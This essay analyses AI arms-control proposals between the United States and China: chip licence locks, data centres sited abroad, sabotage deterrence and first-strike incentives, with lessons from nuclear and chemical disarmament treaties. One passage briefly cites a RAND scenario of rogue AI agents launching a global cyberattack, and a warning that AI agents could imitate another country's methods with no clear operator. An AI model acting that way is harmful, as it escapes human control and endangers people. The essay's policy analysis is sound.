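Two RAND proposals would make AI systems harder to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Both proposals would reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but a data centre that can survive a surprise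 attack can also survive one meant to enforce a destruction clause.

### Blaming the wrong country

A state that loses a data centre may not know who is responsible, especially if the cause was a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, and that the attacker could be a group of AI agents with no clear operator. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, officials in a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the source was a key need.

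Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who carried it out. That may be true of deterrence, but the victim can still retaliate against an innocent country.

Blaming another country for what may have been an accident has contributed to war before. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the most likely cause was a fire in the ship's coal store. The countries were already quarrelling over Cuba, so the explosion was only part of the reason for the war.

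Computer attacks have misled investigators too. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Twenty years later, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Neither mistake led to war, partly because investigators had time to correct it.

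Attribution is much easier with licence locks than with covert sabotage, where the attacker has every reason to hide the evidence. If chips stop because a licence was not renewed, the rival's signing records and the last message each chip received should show why. A treaty could also require the rival to announce any deliberate lapse at once, so that an unannounced stoppage would look more like a fault or a third party's attack.

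### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A mainly guards against escalation by putting each country's new data centres on foreign soil near its rival. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a third world war could easily follow if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. Seizing American data centres in Mongolia should cause less bloodshed, and he hopes it would help avert such a war rather than start one.

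An exchange of strikes offers a way out of a conflict only if both governments treat it as the end of the matter. Iran's announced attack on the base in Qatar partly worked this way, since it let both sides stop for a while. During a war over Taiwan, however, destroying data centres would be another part of the fighting and would not resolve the dispute over Taiwan.

Defending the sites could also start the larger war that placing them abroad is supposed to prevent. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American aircraft could reach it only through Chinese or Russian airspace. If the United States tried to defend its data centres there, its pilots might have to fight their way in. China would find it even harder to reinforce its sites in Canada, which is next to the United States and far from Chinese bases. The arrangement is safest if both owners accept that they will not defend their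 sites and keep no forces ready to do so.

The hosts may not accept such an arrangement. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason was that the United States could easily attack Canada. In 2025 President Trump repeatedly called for Canada to become the 51st American state, so Canadians might be wary of a treaty that gave American troops a reason to enter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compiled the reactions, thinks getting hosts to agree would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the arrangement made economic sense.

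Kokotajlo answers that other countries could volunteer to host the data centres. A host would gain money and geopolitical influence, and it could ask for part ownership of the data centres or a right to see what they were used for. Mongolia, for example, might otherwise get no share in the AI economy. These are good reasons to negotiate, and some governments probably would. But the choice of hosts is limited, because a host must be within the rival's reach, have room for an enormous power supply, and be somewhere the owner is willing to leave the data centres undefended.

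The security guarantees that Friedman expects hosts to bargain for could also widen the fighting. If Russia guaranteed Mongolia's territory, for example, a Chinese seizure of American data centres there could lead to a conflict with Russia. A host that signed the clause would therefore have to promise that neither its forces nor its allies would resist a seizure.

### What the first mover gains

The owner of exposed data centres would also face what Friedman calls "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure. Unlike a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, it may feel it has to act before its rival does. In 1967 Israel, expecting war with Egypt, destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a few hours. The aircraft were dangerous in the air but nearly helpless on their runways, so attacking first gave a huge advantage.

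Strategists say that a situation has first-strike stability if neither side would do better by striking first, even in a crisis. Suppose a government values peace at *W*, striking first at *F* and being struck first at *S*, and thinks its rival will attack with probability *p* if it waits. Waiting is then worth *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *W*, so striking first is better when:

*p* > (*W* − *F*) ÷ (*W* − *S*)

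The table uses invented values, with *S* set to 15. Peace is worth 100 in normal times but only 60 in a crisis, when the agreement may soon collapse.

| Value of striking first | Chance of attack that justifies it in normal times | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20: the rival retaliates almost fully | 94% | 89% |
| 50: the rival's retaliation is half effective | 59% | 22% |
| 90: the rival can barely retaliate | 12% | Any chance at all |

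The risk of escalation depends most on whether the first strike weakens the retaliation. Each government's fear of attack can also increase the other's. If China thinks the United States expects an attack, China has more reason to expect one itself.

Licence locks give little advantage to the side that moves first. If the United States stopped sending licences to Chinese chips, China could respond by withholding its own, and American chips would stop when their current licences expired. Destroying China's signing equipment would not help the United States, because American chips would still receive no new licences. With one-hour licences, the side that moved first would gain an hour at most. It would gain far more if it had secretly disabled the locks on its own chips, so random testing of installed chips guards against surprise attack as well as cheating.

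Foreign siting is stable for a related reason. American troops near Canada could seize the Chinese data centres there, but that would not stop Chinese troops from entering Mongolia to seize American ones. Friedman's comparison therefore misses an important feature of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers protected their missiles but left their cities exposed, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their defences against attack. Under MACD, data centres correspond to the cities, and the signing keys and the forces that would carry out a seizure need protection, as the missiles did.

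The objection becomes stronger as AI takes over military work. If the data centres in Mongolia also ran the AI that planned American cyber operations or directed missile defences, destroying them would weaken the American response, and China would gain more by moving first. By the late 2030s it may be hard to keep military systems off the exposed chips.

An owner who expects a data centre to be seized could also use it first, by copying out its best models or starting the forbidden research at once. By 2040, the owner might need only about a day to finish. A false alarm about an imminent seizure could therefore cause a real violation, which would give China a good reason to attack.

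Cold storage creates another temptation, because once both sides had lost their newer compute, a country that destroyed its rival's reserve would have a near-monopoly on AI. The United States would start with ten times China's reserve, and an attack on Chinese cold storage would strike Chinese territory. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is most worrying in this situation. Following RAND's advice on resilience would help without weakening the clause, since both countries could disperse and protect their reserves while leaving their newer data centres exposed.

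These arguments rest on a model and on nuclear history. Nobody knows how leaders would behave if a neighbour could destroy so much of their economy, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* warns that enormous stakes and uncertainty make calculations about AI deterrence volatile.

### Switching off before destroying

In October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade instead, which he could tighten or lift. Six days after he announced it, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. American officials learned decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

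Letting chips' licences lapse has advantages over destroying the chips as a first step. The chips remain valuable, and the violator can regain their use by admitting inspectors. An owner whose chips have been destroyed has less to lose from continuing to fight. If both sides let licences lapse, neither can use the affected chips to race ahead while they negotiate.

The 1962 blockade of Cuba also carried risks, including a confrontation between American ships and a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. A similar misunderstanding could arise if the chips stopped working just as troops began moving towards the data centres, because the owner would think the troops were preparing to seize them. The government that stopped the chips should immediately explain why it did so and what would restart them, and keep its forces where they are.

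The most dangerous case would arise if a violator's chips kept running after their licences expired. Its rival would know that the locks had failed and might have less than a day to act before the intelligence explosion finished. The rival could then only accept the result, send troops or launch missiles. The violator would know this and expect an attack at any moment.

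## What nuclear and chemical disarmament practice shows

Since the 1980s, governments have eliminated thousands of nuclear missiles and more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by agreement. In nearly every case, the owner destroyed its own weapons while foreign inspectors watched. Dismantling AI hardware at the outset would work the same way. MACD and the MIRI draft's Protective Actions would instead let a rival destroy the hardware.

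### How the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing, because two nuclear-armed rivals each gave up missiles that worked. By July 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data and let Americans watch the destruction, according to the Department of Defense. The process had four steps:

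1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases.
2. Inspectors visited the bases 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and compared the lists with what they found.
3. The owner destroyed the missiles in front of the other side's inspectors. As Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes, crews blew up unarmed missiles and burned their stages, or cut missiles in half and removed the wings and tails.
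4. Inspections continued until May 31, 2001 (State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001)), ten years after the deadline for destroying the last missile.

Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles given up, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but both sides ended with none. MACD would leave the United States with ten times China's compute, an outcome it would be harder to persuade China to accept.

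Inspectors had to watch factories as well as bases. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk went on making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors stayed at the factory gate for years and could scan containers large enough to hold an SS-20. An AI agreement that allowed some kinds of chip and banned others would probably need inspectors at fab gates for the same reason.

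The treaty let owners remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before they destroyed a missile. This was tolerable because a warhead is much less threatening without a missile to carry it. Letting a violator keep its model weights would be riskier. The violator could run them on any suitable chips it had left, whereas fitting an old warhead to a different missile takes a good deal of engineering.

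### Why destroying chemical weapons took 26 years

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on April 29, 1997, and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. The treaty's annex on the *Order of destruction* was meant to ensure that no state became less secure during the process. Every owner had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and the rest within ten. A dismantling agreement for chips could borrow this schedule, because equal percentages would keep the ratio between American and Chinese compute constant until the end.

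Most owners missed the original deadline. The members extended it to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed, but the two largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed that too. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed 60 percent of its roughly 40,000 tons and the United States 90 percent of its roughly 28,000, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on July 7, 2023, more than 16 years after the original deadline. By then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide (OPCW (2023)).

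The delays happened because nerve agent is difficult to destroy without endangering people nearby, Russia was short of money, and some American communities fought plans for incinerators. Even Albania, which had only 16 tons, finished late, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Chips should be much quicker to destroy, since an industrial shredder can safely destroy one in seconds.

In December 2011 the other members let Russia, the United States and Libya continue destroying their stockpiles past the final deadline if they reported their progress and accepted inspections. Iran objected that the members should have declared a violation and reported it to the UN. Leniency was reasonable because inspectors already knew where the weapons were and could see the stockpiles shrinking. A similar delay in destroying chips would be dangerous if the chips kept running in the meantime. A dismantling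 agreement should require owners to switch off all the chips and inspectors to seal them in the first weeks, so that slow destruction gives nobody an advantage.

### South Africa and Libya gave up their programmes

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. In 1990 its government began taking them apart in secret, and in July 1991 it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President F. W. de Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993. By then officials had destroyed most of the design documents, and the IAEA had to confirm that South Africa had dismantled weapons no inspector had ever seen.

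IAEA inspectors interviewed people from South Africa's nuclear weapons programme and used the enrichment plants' operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the country could have made. They concluded that its declaration was consistent with this estimate. Measurement errors left some room for doubt, but the government wanted the inspectors to succeed and gave them wide access. Reconstructing the history of a data centre would similarly depend on electricity bills, purchase records and interviews with staff, and a government that had cheated could deny inspectors all three.

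Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programmes, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. In January 2004 an aircraft took about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and a ship collected most of the rest in March. Removal was quick partly because Libya had bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network, had not yet enriched any significant amount of uranium, and still had many parts in crates.

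Destroying Libya's chemical weapons took much longer. Libya had declared about 1,400 tons of chemicals by 2004, but after rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported hundreds of mustard-gas shells he had hidden. North Korean officials said in March 2011 that Libya had been tricked into disarming before it was attacked. A government that gave up its chips while others secretly kept theirs might fear the same outcome, especially if it thought superintelligence would determine which governments ruled the others.

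### What bombs and inspectors destroyed in Iraq

Iraq provides an unusually direct comparison between force and inspection. An American-led coalition bombed the country for six weeks in early 1991. In April, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, supervised by the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

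UNSCOM's report of January 1999 gave Iraq's own account of the roughly 128,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, that it had when the war began:

| What happened to them | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The war destroyed them | About 42,000 | 33% |
| Iraq destroyed them without inspectors | About 30,000 | 23% |
| They survived and Iraq declared them | About 56,000 | 44% |

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of nearly 40,000 of the surviving munitions, including most of the filled ones. It could confirm only about 34,000 of the munitions lost in the war, because the bombed storage sites were too badly damaged for an exact count. A government that bombed a data centre might likewise be unable to tell how many chips had been inside.

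The contrast was greater for the nuclear programme. When the bombing began, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's survey of the air war. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The coalition also missed Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, which Iraq said made animal feed. UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996, the year after Iraq admitted its purpose.

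Inspectors in Iraq did so well partly because the country had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. They could go almost anywhere and stay for years, but Iraq still obstructed them until they left in December 1998. Neither the United States nor China would accept such terms in peacetime.

Iraq destroyed its own weapons in secret and kept poor records, so years later it could not prove they were gone. This contributed to the mistaken case for war in 2003. Similarly, an owner that destroys its chips to keep them from a rival, as Kokotajlo expects under MACD, could leave that rival unsure whether the chips are gone. The rival might then attack to destroy chips that no longer exist.

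### Syria after 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September under American and Russian pressure, partly to avert the strikes (Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

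By threatening force, the United States got Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons in nine months without firing a missile. Six weeks of bombing had failed to achieve the same in Iraq. But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018, and the United States responded with air strikes both times (Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). By January 2026, OPCW investigators had identified those responsible for seven chemical attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

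OPCW inspectors knew from 2014 that the Syrian declaration had gaps. They listed 26 unresolved issues and had settled only seven of them by May 2026. President Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024 made a proper search possible, because the new government opened sites and archives. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes what inspectors had learned by late May:

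- Syria had declared 26 locations, and more than 100 others may have been involved.
- Inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations, and at least four of them might be places that Syria should have declared.
- At several undeclared sites they had just found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents.
- Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them.

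Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN News' *Syria*). A UN official told the Security Council that the new government had declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents in June (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. They found more suspicious equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

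The major discoveries came 17 months after Assad fell, with the government's help. Investigators might therefore correctly suspect a covert AI project for a decade without finding it.

Bombing has made the search harder. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that repeated Israeli attacks had endangered inspectors and at times stopped their work completely. An AI agreement that allowed both inspections and strikes would have to specify which comes first, because inspectors can't work at a site that somebody may bomb.

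### Inspecting a suspected violation

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a strong right to investigate one another. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The rules are in Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which is Article IX of the treaty:

1. The accuser submits its request and evidence to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council.
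2. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.
4. Inspectors report what they found and how well the accused cooperated. The council then decides whether a violation has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right.

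The accused country may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the treaty's verification annex, it can also wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and the inspection can last 84 hours. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the accused country could have five days before inspectors enter and eight and a half before they finish. Eight and a half days is more than half the length of the 14.6-day intelligence explosion estimated for 2033.

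No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and the OPCW's staff can't start one themselves (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). Governments may not want to reveal how they learned of a violation, or may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state. They may also expect the accused to demand an inspection in return. They have preferred specially arranged missions, such as those in Syria, or have asked suspects to investigate themselves. In November 2026 Britain again asked Sudan to investigate itself, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

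*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. One of the three targets was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had found no forbidden activity the previous November. Drafters of an AI agreement could deal with governments' reluctance to request inspections by having the inspectorate visit a set number of randomly chosen sites each month, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

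The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much weaker rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an on-site inspection within 96 hours. The treaty has not taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The MIRI-related draft published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also requires a vote in favour.

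| Treaty | Rule for inspecting a suspect | If the council cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members oppose it | Inspectors go |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | At least 30 of 51 members must approve | Inspectors stay at home |
| Draft AI treaty | A majority of the 15-member council must approve | Inspectors stay at home |

A great power with allies on the council could probably stop an inspection under the draft AI treaty more easily than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but that speed would not help if the council took days to assemble a majority.

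### Referral and the return of sanctions on Iran

Inspectors can't punish the serious violations they find. The IAEA's board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights and refer grave cases to the UN. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, in 2021 and regained it in July 2026.

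Enforcement through referral to the UN Security Council is slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, more than four years after the revelation. It imposed broad sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, three and a half years after the board had referred its case.

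The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure to prevent such delays. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany complained on August 28, 2025. On September 19, only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

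The mechanism worked as intended, but Russia and China called it invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, which need customs officers and banks in every country to apply them. A licence lock also imposes its penalty unless somebody acts to prevent it, but it would work even if other governments objected, because the chips would stop running. However, a thirty-day delay would be too long to stop a fast intelligence explosion.

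### No disarmament treaty lets one party destroy another's facilities

No such permission appears in the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test-ban treaty or New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Their remedies are consultation, inspection, loss of rights, referral to the UN and withdrawal. The MIRI draft borrows much of its structure from these treaties, but its article on Protective Actions has no counterpart in them.

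Resolution 687 came closest, because it gave UN inspectors power to destroy Iraqi weapons on Iraqi soil, but it was an order from the Security Council to a defeated country. The United States and Britain justified bombing Iraq in 1998 and invading it in 2003 by arguing that Iraq's breaches of the resolution had revived the council's 1990 authorisation of force. Many governments and lawyers rejected that argument. In 2013 the council warned Syria that it would impose measures for non-compliance, but doing so would have required another vote, which Russia could veto.

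In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. Each list shows a rival where valuable targets are so that it can avoid them, whereas MACD would use the same kind of list to identify what to destroy. Governments that want honest lists under MACD may have to offer some of the same protection, for example by promising not to touch declared data centres while inspectors have full access.

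### How long the agreements lasted

| Agreement | In operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994–2002 | It collapsed over a secret enrichment programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Still in force |
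| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 in full | The United States left; Iran later exceeded the limits |

Four of these six agreements lasted longer than the ten years needed for a slowdown from 2030 to 2040, which is fairly encouraging, but inspections often stopped before the treaties did. New START took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. Each side spent almost six of the treaty's 15 years without inspecting the other's bases. Both could still watch missile silos by satellite, but satellite images would reveal little about what a data centre was computing.

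Governments also tolerate suspected violations for a long time. The United States raised concerns about Russian breaches of the INF Treaty from at least 2013 before responding by withdrawing in 2019 (NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*). Sixteen days after withdrawing, it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. It was able to test so soon because it had kept similar missiles for its ships. An AI company that had kept its forbidden methods ready could resume work just as fast.

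Inspectorates can also run out of money. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid US contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) said Washington had paid 20 percent of its €17 million share by October. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria. An AI inspectorate would need several years' funding in advance, because otherwise the United States or China could weaken monitoring by withholding payment, without expelling any inspectors.

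### How far compute resembles weapons

In some respects, AI hardware is better suited to arms control than most weapons. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced fabs need, whereas many countries can make nerve agents. Large data centres are easier to find than chemical shells, and inspectors can count chips by serial number, as they counted missiles.

Destroying AI chips would involve much larger quantities than destroying missiles did. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, or about two and a half a day. Eliminating ten million H100s in the same time would mean destroying more than 9,000 a day. Shredding chips at that rate is feasible, but production would have to stop at the start, as it did under the INF Treaty. If the world's compute kept growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, it would grow twelvefold in those three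 years, and destruction would never catch up with production.

Chips also become obsolete within a few years, while the bombs found in Syria in 2026 had outlasted the government that hid them. Obsolescence helps Plan A, because a hidden stock of old chips matters less each year that newer ones appear. It does not help after a freeze or a general dismantling, when nobody is making better chips.

The greatest difference is that owners want to keep their chips. South Africa's leaders had come to see their bombs as a liability, and the superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons after 1991. Unlike a missile in a silo, a data centre earns money every day, and by the late 2030s it might also support most of the economy around it.

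An AI agreement usually forbids certain uses of chips but lets their owners keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and are held in amounts suited to it. Chlorine shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. Waterworks need it, so nobody proposed removing it from Syria along with the sarin, and Syrian forces kept using it as a weapon.

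Uranium enrichment is probably the best parallel, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The 2015 deal let Iran keep about 6,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and limited how far it could enrich uranium and how much it could store. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors sealed the surplus centrifuges in storage instead of destroying them, much as Plan A would put chips in cold storage.

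After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to bomb grade, partly with newer centrifuges it had continued to develop. Each step was too small to end the deal immediately. The limits held back Iran's program while both sides wanted the deal, but Iran still had the machines and the knowledge when the deal failed. Chips that inspectors had sealed in storage would be quicker to restart than centrifuges, and better algorithms could by then have made them far more useful.
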